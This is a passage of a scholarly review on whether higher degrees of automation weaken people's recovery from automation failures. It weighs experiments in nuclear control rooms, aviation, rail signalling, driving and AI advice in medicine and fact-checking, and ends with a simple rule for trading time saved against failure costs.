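**Eight crews may be too few.** By our calculation, a study of eight crews would detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two degrees of automation less than a quarter of the time. Griffiths and colleagues found a delay of about that size, but with 204 students. Jamieson and Skraaning concede that their statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, may have been low for response time and task performance, so they added data from two more scenarios in the same series. According to Skraaning and Jamieson, this raised the power to 0.94, and the degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time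 (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70).

This is their best reply, and Endsley's commentary did not address it. It makes a large loss of recovery unlikely in this kind of work. But power is calculated for an effect of a particular size, so a power of 0.94 doesn't rule out effects smaller than the one they assumed. An estimate of the difference in seconds, with a confidence interval, would be more useful to an engineer than either p-value.

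**The awareness measure was new.** At the end of each run, the researchers asked operators to rate how important various plant readings had been, from 1 to 6, rather than freezing the simulation to question them. They scored each rating by whether it agreed with a judgement experts had made in advance. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and that the scores partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. Endsley objects that nobody had validated the questionnaire, and that by the end of a run operators may have worked out what they had not understood at the time.

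Skraaning and Jamieson reply that no awareness measure has been validated enough in process control, and that the stuck valve was a recurring problem that operators kept in mind throughout the run. The questionnaire grew out of an earlier eye-tracking method that measured whether operators looked at the important displays. In two studies, scores from that method correlated with freeze-test scores at about 0.5 in absolute value. This is only indirect evidence for the questionnaire that replaced it.

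General knowledge can't easily explain the trend, because the same operators, with the same knowledge, worked at all four degrees of automation. The other criticisms are harder to answer. With SAGAT, operators would have had to say whether the valve was open and what would happen to the pressure next, while on this questionnaire they had to say which readings mattered. More automation may have helped them see what was important and still left them less sure of the plant's state at a given moment. The result therefore contradicts the navigation and robot-arm findings less directly than the shared term "situation awareness" suggests.

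**Nobody measured routine performance.** The lumberjack effect is a trade-off between routine performance and recovery after a failure. Wickens and colleagues rightly argue that an experiment that measures only one side can't test the whole trade-off, but recovery, the disputed side, can be tested alone. In their own meta-analysis, they counted the navigation experiment as evidence on recovery without having a routine result for it. The missing measure also matters because, if the automation made little difference to routine work, we would not expect it to make much difference after a failure either. The operators' ratings suggest that the degrees of automation felt different to use, but they don't show whether the automation changed how well crews worked.

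**The crews may have expected the fault.** Every run included a stuck valve, so Endsley doubts it surprised anyone after the first run. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that they randomised the order of the conditions. They also say the solution, closing the block valve, was far from obvious, because some crews found it late or never and others had to work it out again in a later run. Endsley also thought the crews had no competing tasks. Skraaning and Jamieson deny this, saying that problems built up in parallel as each run went on.

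Randomising the order keeps expectation from favouring one degree of automation over another, but the fault is no longer a surprise once crews have seen it. Surprise was also limited within each run, because the first phase was meant to let the crew observe the failure. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether crews could deal with a known fault under pressure. The 747 crew over the Pacific, by contrast, did not know anything was wrong until the autopilot reached its limit.

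The operators' ratings deserve more weight. Operators reported more difficulty with the procedure system and more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation. Wickens and colleagues consider this direct support for the lumberjack effect. Skraaning and Jamieson answer that the effect does not cover opinions, and that operators may have disliked the automation because it was new to them. The ratings are probably good evidence that the more automated system was harder to work with, but weaker evidence about recovery, because people judge their own awareness badly and the crews' measured performance did not get worse.

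These objections reflect a disagreement about what would count as evidence against the lumberjack effect. Skraaning and Jamieson treat the effect as a universal prediction, which a well-run experiment in realistic work can contradict. Endsley treats it as a probabilistic claim that more automation makes trouble more likely, though other factors, such as good displays, can prevent it. On Endsley's reading, one experiment without an effect proves little. But unless supporters specify how much more likely trouble becomes, and under what conditions, no result could count against their claim.

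### A search for operators out of the loop

Jamieson and Skraaning also looked for the out-of-the-loop problem itself. In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 percent of reactor power and did the basic monitoring. The operators, who had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, had to help when something failed. If high automation puts professionals out of the loop, it should have done so here.

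The researchers searched the data for unusually low awareness or poor performance, had a plant expert press a button whenever a crew seemed to be out of the loop, and checked video, simulator logs and interviews. They found 17 probable cases out of 144. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the performance losses they had expected were absent.

The search would probably have caught dramatic lapses, such as a crew ignoring an alarm for several minutes, but it could easily have missed a general slowing. A 12-second delay, like the one Griffiths and colleagues measured in students, would not stand out if it affected nearly everyone. The search also did not compare high automation with low, so it had no baseline that could reveal such a delay.

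Even if none of the 144 cases was a genuine dramatic lapse, the true rate could be as high as about 2 percent, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval by our calculation, treating the cases as independent. A lapse in one of every 50 failures would matter a great deal in a nuclear plant.

An older Halden experiment shows why good comparisons are rare in realistic work. In 1998, two plant experts and a nuclear engineer classified six scenarios by their degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from records of how often automatic devices acted, how long they ran and how often operators took over manually. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula. A whole plant may have no single degree of automation, because it contains many automatic devices that switch on and off as conditions change. The procedure experiments avoided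 this problem by varying only one aid.

### Controllers, pilots and signallers

The evidence outside nuclear power is just as limited. Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. According to Balfe, Sharples and Wilson in *Impact of Automation*, controllers performed better with the aid, but only when it detected every conflict. When the aid was unreliable, they tended to do better manually, but the difference was not significant (Endsley gives p = 0.14). The controllers always used the less reliable aid last, so practice may also have affected the comparison.

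In the meta-analysis, this experiment has a correlation of zero for every outcome, and Jamieson and Skraaning cite it as evidence against the lumberjack effect. A zero for routine performance is hard to reconcile with the benefit that Balfe and colleagues describe. The experiment also compared having an aid with having none, and the aid only supplied information, so the results can't show whether controllers would recover worse from failures of automation that chose or carried out actions.

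The clearest sign of harm among professionals comes from Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, in which inaccurate displays greatly impaired pilots' performance. Jamieson and Skraaning's table lists this experiment only as a benefit for routine performance. The table follows the categories of the meta-analysis, which had no value for the pilots' recovery performance because their aid kept running and gave wrong advice. A reader of the table would therefore conclude that no study of professionals had found harm.

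Balfe and colleagues tested real automation with people who used it every day. Six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there, controlled simulated trains on their own stretch of railway. In the manual condition, they set every route themselves. With "auto-routes", trains followed fixed paths unless the signaller intervened. With Automatic Route Setting, a program used the timetable to choose routes and settle conflicts between trains. Each condition lasted 30 minutes, and halfway through, the researchers announced that a platform at a busy station had closed.

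| Measure | Manual | Auto-routes | Automatic Route Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance against the timetable (percent) | 75 | 82 | 85 |
| Workload before the closure (scale of 1 to 9) | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Sitting back and watching (seconds per 15 minutes) | 22 | 236 | 365 |

Both kinds of automation improved performance significantly. Automatic Route Setting, the most automated system, did not perform significantly better than auto-routes, so Balfe and colleagues suggest that a middle level may provide much of the benefit at lower cost. After the closure, workload rose most under Automatic Route Setting, from 1.8 to 3.7, but remained lower than in the other two conditions.

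The signallers with the most automation spent much of their time sitting back, as the out-of-the-loop argument would predict, but they knew what the program would get wrong. When the platform closed, they placed electronic reminders on the signals around it to stop the program from sending trains there. A newcomer who trusted the program might not have done this. The experiment does not show whether they handled the disruption equally well at every degree of automation, because the performance score covered the whole half-hour. Balfe and colleagues also did not measure situation awareness, because no validated measure existed for signalling. The closure was announced, so the signallers did not have to discover it.

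These results are easier to compare side by side:

| Study | Participants | Routine performance with more automation | Performance when something went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarter and Schroeder | 27 pilots | Better | Worse, especially with recommendations |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | Air traffic controllers | Better, as Balfe and colleagues describe it | No significant difference |
| First procedure experiment | Six people, mostly engineers | Better | No significant difference |
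| Second procedure experiment | Eight nuclear crews | Not measured | No significant difference |
| Balfe and colleagues | Six rail signallers | Better | Not measured separately |

The benefit in routine work carries over to professionals fairly well. It is uncertain whether they also perform worse after the automation fails. Three studies found no significant loss of performance, but two of them were very small and the third tested an aid that only gave information. The pilots did perform worse, but this was after the automation gave wrong advice, not after it stopped working.

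Recent nuclear simulator studies are more realistic but provide little evidence about how well people recover from automation failures. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared two intermediate levels of automation for an emergency procedure, using students who worked alone. At the lower level, the system acted only with the operator's approval. At the higher level, it acted without approval except in particular circumstances. Students felt more time pressure at the higher level (28 against 19 on a 100-point scale) but responded faster to a second task (10.1 seconds against 12.5). Watkins and colleagues, who appear to report the same experiment and another, conclude that more automation did not consistently lower workload.

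Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, compared several degrees of automation for controlling a simulated steam generator. Consensual operation and high automation gave the best overall results. This is evidence against choosing less automation by default. But the ranking combines different aspects of effectiveness, so a system could rank first and still leave operators badly prepared for a breakdown.

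### What accident records can show

Supporters of the lumberjack effect also rely on accidents involving experienced crews. Gawron's 2019 review documents 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation. Endsley classified 58 percent of them as involving loss of awareness or the out-of-the-loop problem, 27 percent confusion about what the automation was doing, and 36 percent difficulty directing it, with some in more than one group.

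These cases are good evidence that even trained and experienced people can lose track of what a machine is doing. But without information about flights that didn't end in an accident, they can't show how recovery varies with the degree of automation.

Suppose that 95 percent of flight hours are highly automated and the rest have little automation, and that 20 accidents happen in the first group and 5 in the second. Highly automated flight then has more accidents, but its accident rate per hour is almost five times lower. These rates would still depend on both how often the automation fails and how well crews recover when it does. To separate the two, we would need to know how many failures crews dealt with safely, and such events leave much less of a record than a crash.

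Hindsight is also a problem. An investigator who knows that a crew missed a warning will naturally describe the crew as unaware, but crews in manual aircraft miss warnings too. Gawron chose only events related to automation, so the review has no manual accidents for comparison.

Accident records are better at showing how automation fails. Skraaning and Jamieson used them this way, which led them to a wider argument about what researchers should count as a failure.

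### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument grew out of the stuck valve. If an automation failure means that the aid itself breaks down, the Halden experiment did not include one. If it means any behaviour that the user did not expect, a trainee's misunderstanding of a perfectly good autopilot would count. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that a definition can be too narrow or too broad to be useful, and proposed a classification for designing experiments. Fifteen commentaries followed. After revisions, the classification has four groups, illustrated here with aviation cases that Randall Mumaw supplied:

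- **Elementary failures:** part of the automation breaks down or loses power, or an instrument it needs stops working. On Midwest Express flight 490, ice on the instruments deprived the crew of reliable airspeed readings.
- **Systemic failures:** the parts work together badly. A faulty sensor may feed false data to a working program, or the automation may operate in conditions it was not designed for. On Air Transat flight 236, an automatic system hid the failure of a component by compensating for it.
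- **Breakdowns in human-automation interaction:** the design misleads the user, for example by entering a mode that is hard to see. Skraaning and Jamieson place Turkish Airlines flight 1951 here as well as among the systemic failures.
- **Human and organisational slips:** someone switches the automation off by accident, as on Eastern Air Lines flight 401, or has had too little training to use it.

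In *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues proposed a complementary classification based on how people use skills, rules and knowledge. They noted that operators mainly care about losing the automation's support, whatever the technical cause. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw argued that the main job of human factors specialists is to make sure the display shows what the automation is doing, including when it works as designed and an accident still follows.

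Endsley objected that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different groups, and Skraaning and Jamieson accepted this. A technical cause may indeed make no difference to the person in charge. An infusion pump that stops because of a broken motor needs the same response as one that stops because of a programming error, provided the same alarm sounds. What should matter more is what the person has to work out before taking over:

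| What happens | What the doctor has to do |
|---|---|
| The pump stops and an alarm sounds | Give the drug by hand |
| The pump stops silently | Notice that it has stopped, then give the drug by hand |
| The pump delivers the wrong dose | Notice the error, overrule the pump and correct the dose |
| The pump delivers the programmed dose to a patient for whom it is unsafe | Recognise that the usual rule does not apply, though nothing has malfunctioned, and then overrule the pump |

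When operators are told that the automation has stopped working, their performance depends mostly on whether they can still do the task themselves, which is what the robot-arm experiment tested. If the automation stops silently, their vigilance and awareness matter too. Wrong output adds another difficulty because it gives them a reason to believe that all is well.

Operation outside design limits can be harder still, because the machine may have no fault to find. The person has to know what the designers assumed and notice that the assumption no longer holds. Experience may help most here. In a passage that Skraaning and Jamieson quote, Shayne Loft, who studies automation in air traffic control and defence, observed that most experiments present failures at random, so participants can't learn when to expect one. In the field, reliability depends on the situation, and experienced people can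 often predict when they will need to step in, as Balfe's signallers did when the platform closed.

A degree of automation could therefore be safe for one kind of failure and dangerous for another. It takes separate experiments to test whether professionals catch wrong output and whether they still have the manual skill to take over after a sudden, announced shutdown. In the Halden experiment, crews who knew about a stuck valve coped equally well at every degree of automation, which is compatible with pilots being misled by a bad recommendation.

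Failures in which the parts of a system work together badly are common in accident reports but rare in experiments. Skraaning and Jamieson are now studying them with nuclear operators at Halden. Before testing remedies, they want to establish whether such failures make the operators' work harder in a realistic simulator.

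## Does the trade-off appear in partly automated driving and AI decision aids?

Unlike pilots and nuclear operators, most drivers don't practise taking over when automation fails, although many now supervise cars that steer themselves. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully automated). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in when necessary. At Level 3, the car also watches the road, as long as conditions stay within set limits. As *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* explains, the driver may then do something else until the car issues a takeover request, but has only a limited time to respond to it.

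Going from Level 2 to Level 3 driving automation resembles going from supervisory control to full automation in Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy, because the main change is that the person no longer has to monitor. The box game provided almost no evidence about monitoring.

Drivers also learn of a failure differently at the two levels. A Level 3 car is supposed to sound an alarm, while a Level 2 car may give no sign that its sensors have missed something. In the simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, a Level 2 car follows, without warning, a path that will hit a motorcycle unless the driver intervenes. A driver at Level 3 may be further out of the loop but get a better warning, so comparing the levels can't isolate the effect of looking away unless the warning is the same.

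### Drivers look away more when the car steers

The 2025 meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi covers 41 studies and 1,482 drivers, and compares partial automation (Level 2) with manual driving. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means more of the behaviour under partial automation.

| Outcome | Independent samples | Difference | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
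| Mental workload | 26 | −0.04 | −0.15 to +0.08 |
| Looking away from the driving | 17 | +0.51 | +0.29 to +0.73 |
| Other activities, all studies | 10 | +0.28 | +0.05 to +0.51 |
| Other activities, simulators | 3 | +0.76 | +0.48 to +1.03 |
| Other activities, real roads | 7 | +0.11 | −0.07 to +0.29 |

The result for gaze is the most secure. Some of the off-road glances went to the instrument panel, which a driver might check to supervise the car, but drivers also looked less at the road and more at other off-road areas. The increase in other activities, such as using a phone, comes mostly from three simulator samples, and Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias in that outcome. On real roads, the increase was small and not statistically significant, though it may be larger among people who are used to the technology. In two of the road studies, drivers with Level 2 experience spent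 more time on other activities, or looked at them for longer, while the car was steering.

Supervising the car was about as much work as driving it, except in studies that gave people a second task both when supervising and when driving. In those studies, people reported clearly lower workload with automation (a difference of 0.58). Automation seems to have freed attention, but drivers noticed this only when they had a second task to do.

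*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, an older review by de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), reported more favorable results for workload. On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and 22.7 when the car also steered. But these were all self-ratings, and the review counted any car that controlled both speed and steering as highly automated, whether or not the driver had to watch it. Drivers of such cars also completed 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-car screen as manual drivers.

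The review's finding on situation awareness has held up better. Drivers' awareness improved with automation if they had a reason to look for objects around them, and got worse if they were doing something unrelated to driving. This fits the idea that awareness depends on what drivers do with the attention that automation frees.

Drivers may not realise whether automation is improving or reducing their awareness. Endsley, in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46 percent believed Autopilot improved their awareness and 45 percent reported more complacency. Endsley attributes this to awareness becoming more variable, improving when drivers use the time to look around and worsening when their minds wander.

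### Taking over from the car

Vasta and Biondi left out studies that looked only at takeovers, so their results describe attention but not recovery. For recovery, we have to rely on single experiments.

In *Semi-automated versus highly automated driving in critical situations caused by automation failures*, Strand, Nilsson and colleagues (2014) had 36 participants drive a moving simulator in which the car's automatic braking failed partly or completely. Consistent with the lumberjack effect, participants handled the failures worse in the highly automated car than in the semi-automated one. They also handled complete failures worse than partial ones.

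Two experiments in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) had more complicated results. In one, 24 people drove through a simulated town at four levels of automation. At the two highest, the car controlled both steering and speed, either only at junctions or for the whole drive. Twice in each of these drives, the automation slowed the car for a red light as usual, then switched off 12 to 20 metres before the junction. Ten drivers ran at least one of these lights when the automation was in control only at junctions, and eight did when it was in control throughout. When drivers controlled the speed themselves, only four to six ran any red light on the whole route, though they had many more opportunities.

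People were more likely to miss a failure at a red light when the car controlled its own speed, but letting it do so for longer made no clear difference. As in some of the experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis, the presence of automation mattered more than the amount.

Drivers coped much better with emergencies they could see. In the other experiment, 27 people followed a car that suddenly braked hard, and their own automation switched off at that moment. Five drivers crashed while using adaptive cruise control and steering by hand. Nobody crashed when the car had also been steering, although the gap to the car ahead was about the same (21 metres against 23). Drivers also began to brake sooner with automated steering, after 1.01 seconds instead of 1.29. The difference in crashes could be due to chance (p = 0.06 by our calculation), but the experiment showed no sign that more automation made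 the emergency harder to handle.

These experiments measured both sides of the trade-off. While the automation worked, the most automated car kept closer to the centre of its lane, and its drivers were quicker at a second task. The clearest disadvantage appeared in the failure that drivers had to notice for themselves. But something went wrong about every three minutes, and the researchers had warned drivers to expect it. A commuter whose car has worked for months would probably be less alert than these drivers were.

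Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping the driver in the loop through semi-automated or manual lane changes*, tested whether giving drivers back a small part of the task prepares them to take over. In a simulator at BMW, 85 employees took rides of about 12 minutes in a Level 3 car, with a quiz to play on a tablet. Each ride included four lane changes. On one ride the car changed lanes by itself, on another the driver started each lane change and supervised it with hands on the wheel, and on another the driver changed lanes manually. Every ride ended with an alarm and a car ahead braking hard, with less than five seconds to a collision.

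| Measure | Automatic lane changes | Supervised lane changes | Manual lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until drivers began to brake | 1.81 s | 1.94 s | 1.66 s |
| Time until they were braking hardest | 2.96 s | 2.64 s | 2.49 s |
| Variation in steering angle | 14.1° | 9.7° | 10.0° |
| Share of time looking at the quiz | 62% | 56% | 55% |

Drivers who had taken part in the lane changes looked at the quiz less, reached full braking sooner and steered more smoothly. But those who had supervised the lane changes were the slowest to start braking, perhaps because they weren't sure what the car would do. The intermediate arrangement was therefore not the best on any braking measure, and was worse than full automation on one. The drivers' involvement also didn't clearly make them safer, since the closest they came to a collision did not differ significantly between the three kinds of ride.

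Drivers also rated the manual lane changes as the least useful and least satisfying, so they might not accept the arrangement that best prepared them to take over. Because an alarm alerted the drivers, the results show how well they took over, not whether they would have noticed a failure on their own. Drivers had also encountered the same emergency during practice, so it hardly surprised them.

The main difference between Level 2 and Level 3 is that Level 3 lets the driver stop watching. None of these experiments compares the two levels using the same failure and the same warning, so we can't tell from them how much worse drivers recover when they stop watching.

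### Three ways an AI adviser can do harm

An AI system that advises a doctor leaves the treatment to the doctor, so its failures look different from those of a car. They can do harm in three ways, each of which needs its own test:

| Harm | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | The program names the wrong infection, and the doctor treats it | Mix wrong advice with right advice, and compare the answers with those of people who had no advice |
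| Failing to notice a failure | The program stops reading new blood results, and the doctor assumes that all is well | Stop the program without an alarm, and see who notices |
| Performing badly without the aid | The program is offline, and the doctor diagnoses less accurately than before | Take the program away openly, and compare people who had used more or less of its help |

Studies of AI advice often use the term "over-reliance", which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting wrong output or delegating a decision that should not be delegated. The definition does not include loss of skill.

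Endsley expects the lumberjack effect to apply to AI too. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* describes how people start from a recommendation and then look for information that agrees or disagrees with it, instead of forming their own judgement. If people do this, an AI that shows only evidence should do less harm when it is wrong than one that also gives an answer.

### Showing evidence or giving an answer

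In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this on fact-checking. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. People recruited online then judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The main comparison uses the 280 sentences the checker was least confident about. The checker's verdicts on these were right only 60.5 percent of the time, so anyone who copied them would have done worse than a person working alone.

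Ten separate groups, with 72 people each on average, saw different parts of the checker's output or none of it. Three of them show the pattern best:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

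The fuller output helped more when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong, and its overall benefit was not significant. Evidence alone also helped when the AI was right, and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. It raised overall accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 percent (p = 0.023), though one such result among nine forms of help is not strong support by itself.

A wrong verdict did not significantly lower accuracy when it was shown alone, but it did when it came with reasons or a confidence score, so people may have been persuaded by the supporting material as much as by the answer. The experiment also can't show where the critical boundary lies, because a verdict on a sentence is both an analysis and the answer the person has to give.

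As the same pool of people gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Evidence then no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and by our calculation the full output with a confidence score reduced their odds of being right by about 27 percent. Help that suits beginners may therefore hinder more skilled people.

For the paper's main result, Jain and colleagues used the AI's answers for sentences where its confidence was high and gave the rest to people, along with evidence. This combination was right 91.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone and 89.3 percent when the people had no help. But the ratings without help came from an earlier round, so practice may also explain some of the gain from 89.3 to 91.3 percent.

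*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar pattern in one of its three studies. People who read a language model's explanations agreed readily with correct predictions but were the least likely to override wrong ones, while people who saw only probabilities overrode wrong ones most often. The differences were not significant. The paper calls overriding a wrong prediction "recovery", which is not the same as working without the aid.

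### Recommendations in an emergency

Recommendations did better in an experiment on trauma care. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, showed 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. The clinicians had about two minutes per case to decide, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI in three cases. In three others, a display collected the vital signs and examination findings as they came in. In the remaining six, the same display ended with recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong.

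The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with recommendations as without AI (95 percent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, which was not a significant improvement (0.79 to 1.98). The difference between the two displays was also not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that recommendations work better than information alone.

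The timing of the answers makes it doubtful that the recommendations caused most of the improvement. Both displays were the same until the recommendations appeared, but among final answers given before then, 64 percent were right in the cases with recommendations and 55 percent in the cases with information only. Something other than the advice, possibly chance, must have contributed to the difference.

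The clinicians rarely followed wrong advice. In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared while they were still working on the case. In two of these they switched to a wrong answer, and in six they gave their first answer after seeing the recommendation and got it wrong. Most had already made up their minds, which may be why they resisted bad advice better than the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, but it also limits how much good advice could help them.

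### Agreeing with a wrong answer is not always following it

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised experiment in which an AI produced a diagnosis in every consultation, but only some of the doctors could see it. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its diagnosis made the same error in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent), compared with 19 of 47 (40 percent) for doctors who could not see it. This comparison allows for errors that doctors and the AI make independently because some cases are hard for both.

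The comparison with the hidden diagnoses suggests that the AI accounts for only about 17 percentage points of the 57 percent, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent and 45.5 percent correctly.

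Part of each gap reflects help from correct suggestions, since these figures don't include readings without any suggestion. Still, experience clearly gave the radiologists some protection, but not enough. Experience also helped in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of teaching decisions. When an AI label was wrong, tutors gave a wrong answer 66 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for members of the public.

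Whether advice does more good than harm depends on how often it is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. By our calculation, the feedback would improve their average accuracy unless the AI was wrong in more than 74 percent of cases. For students, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the limit would be 58 percent. We counted every error as equally serious when calculating these limits, although a hospital would consider some errors worse than others.

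### What happens when the AI is gone?

All of these AI experiments measured whether people followed wrong advice. None stopped the AI silently to see who noticed, or removed it to compare how well people who had been getting evidence and people who had been getting answers worked alone. They therefore don't test the full trade-off between routine performance and failure recovery. They also don't show whether a display that protects people from wrong advice keeps them able to work without the AI.

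The fact-checkers got better at working without help, which is mildly reassuring because many of them had probably used the AI in between. But they spent only a few hours on the task, and Jain and colleagues did not compare those who received more help with those who received less.

Mastrianni and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment on nutrition choices that is closer to the question. People who saw only the AI's explanations learned more about nutrition than people who had no AI. Those who also received a recommendation after making their own choice showed no measurable learning. This resembles the result in the life-support task, where students stayed good at the work they kept doing, and it suggests that an AI that supplies answers could leave beginners less prepared to manage without it.

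## How much should be automated when a person must be able to take over?

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two programs. One names the likely illness and leaves the treatment to the doctor. The other also chooses and orders the drug. The second program saves more time while it works, but the doctor may cope less well when it fails. The better choice depends on how much time the second program saves, how often it fails and how much worse its failures are.

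### Weighing time saved against failures

These quantities give a simple rule. The higher degree of automation is worth choosing if

G > p × L

where G is the extra gain per case in routine work, p is the probability that the automation fails in a given case, and L is the extra loss when it does.

In an invented example, the treatment program saves 2 minutes more per case than the diagnostic program, but each failure takes 300 minutes longer to correct. If p is the failure rate, the programs break even when p × 300 = 2, so p is 0.67 percent, or one case in 150.

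| Failure rate | Extra minutes saved in 1,000 cases | Extra minutes lost to failures | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 saved |
| 0.67% | 2,000 | 2,000 | Break-even |
| 1% | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 lost |

This assumes that both programs fail equally often, but the treatment program has more parts and may well fail more. If the diagnostic program fails in 0.5 percent of cases and each failure adds 100 minutes, its failures add an average of 0.5 minutes per case. If the treatment program fails in 0.7 percent of cases and each failure adds 400 minutes, its average is 2.8 minutes. The difference of 2.3 minutes is more than the 2 minutes the treatment program saves, so the hospital should choose the diagnostic program. If both programs failed in 0.5 percent of cases, the treatment program would be the better choice.

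*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses the same kind of reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. The method requires the chance that each one misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how bad each mistake is, and how common failures are. For example, suppose a nurse misses 10 percent of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of normal checks, while a monitor misses 2 percent and raises a false alarm in 5 percent. If a miss loses 300 minutes and a false alarm loses 10, the nurse is the better choice when fewer than about 1.6 percent of checks involve an emergency, and the monitor is better above that, so the better choice can differ between wards.

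Minutes are a poor unit when a failure can kill someone. An average also treats a small chance of disaster as equal to frequent small delays. Partly for this reason, Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other criteria. A hospital might prefer to limit the risk of a death and then choose the fastest arrangement within that limit.

The larger problem is finding values for G and L. The 2014 meta-analysis can't supply them, because its correlations show whether results got better or worse but not by how much. Wickens has tried to fill part of this gap with a computer model of where people look. The model predicts that people look at a display more often if it stands out, if they expect it to change or if it matters to their task, and less often if it takes effort to reach. Wickens reports that it accurately predicted how much worse people did when the simulated robot arm's autopilot failed. That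 is only one task, so a designer would still need to measure recovery on the system being designed.

### When rarer failures cost more

The rule treats the failure rate and the loss per failure as separate numbers, but they may be linked. Endsley's review *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes the automation conundrum, in which people check a reliable machine less. Its rare failures may therefore cause larger losses.

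Halving the treatment program's failure rate reduces the average loss only if the extra loss per failure less than doubles. Suppose engineers cut the failure rate from 1 percent of cases to 0.5 percent, but doctors then check the program less and the extra loss per failure rises from 300 to 700 minutes. The average loss then rises from 3 to 3.5 minutes per case.

We don't know whether losses grow that fast in practice. In the life-support experiments, seeing the aid fail once made students more careful, but a longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. The conundrum justifies measuring recovery again after an upgrade, but it gives little reason to avoid making machines more reliable.

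Both numbers are also harder to estimate when the machine is reliable. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.67 percent, the hospital would need about 450 cases in a row without a failure. Because none of those cases would include a failure, the hospital would have to stage failures in a simulator to measure how well doctors recover.

The loss can also grow with time. In the talk *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) describes how this could happen in cars. Early automation handles common, minor hazards, leaving drivers with the difficult ones and less regular practice. Driving becomes more dangerous if drivers' skill at handling moderate hazards declines faster than engineers can automate the response to them. An estimate of L from drivers who learned in manual cars may therefore be too low for the next generation. Bainbridge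 feared a similar loss of skill between generations of plant operators.

### Keeping people active in the task

Endsley's main advice is to keep people active in the task, while Onnasch and colleagues want people to help both choose and carry out actions where recovery matters.

The two pieces of advice aren't quite the same. A doctor who works out the diagnosis from the raw readings and then lets a program choose and deliver the drug is active in Endsley's sense, but takes no part in the actions. If the program stopped, that doctor would know what was wrong with the patient but might be slow to treat it. Following the advice of Onnasch and colleagues guards better against that delay. It also gives up more routine performance, since automating the carrying out of actions produced the largest gain in Endsley and Kaber's box game.

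Endsley has since become more cautious about automating decisions. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, cite Endsley's 2017 advice to automate only where necessary and at the lowest possible level, and to prefer automation that gathers information. In practice this is close to what Onnasch and colleagues recommend, because both Endsley and Onnasch's team would give the doctor better information and be reluctant to hand the treatment over to automation.

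The *Automation* chapter of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard goes further. It requires designers to give users an active role through "relevant and meaningful tasks", whatever the level of automation. The stated reason is that "User awareness of system state cannot be sustained passively." That is too absolute, since students in the box game understood more when the computer helped to choose. The requirement that tasks be relevant is more useful, because it rules out busywork such as the written log that Bainbridge criticised.

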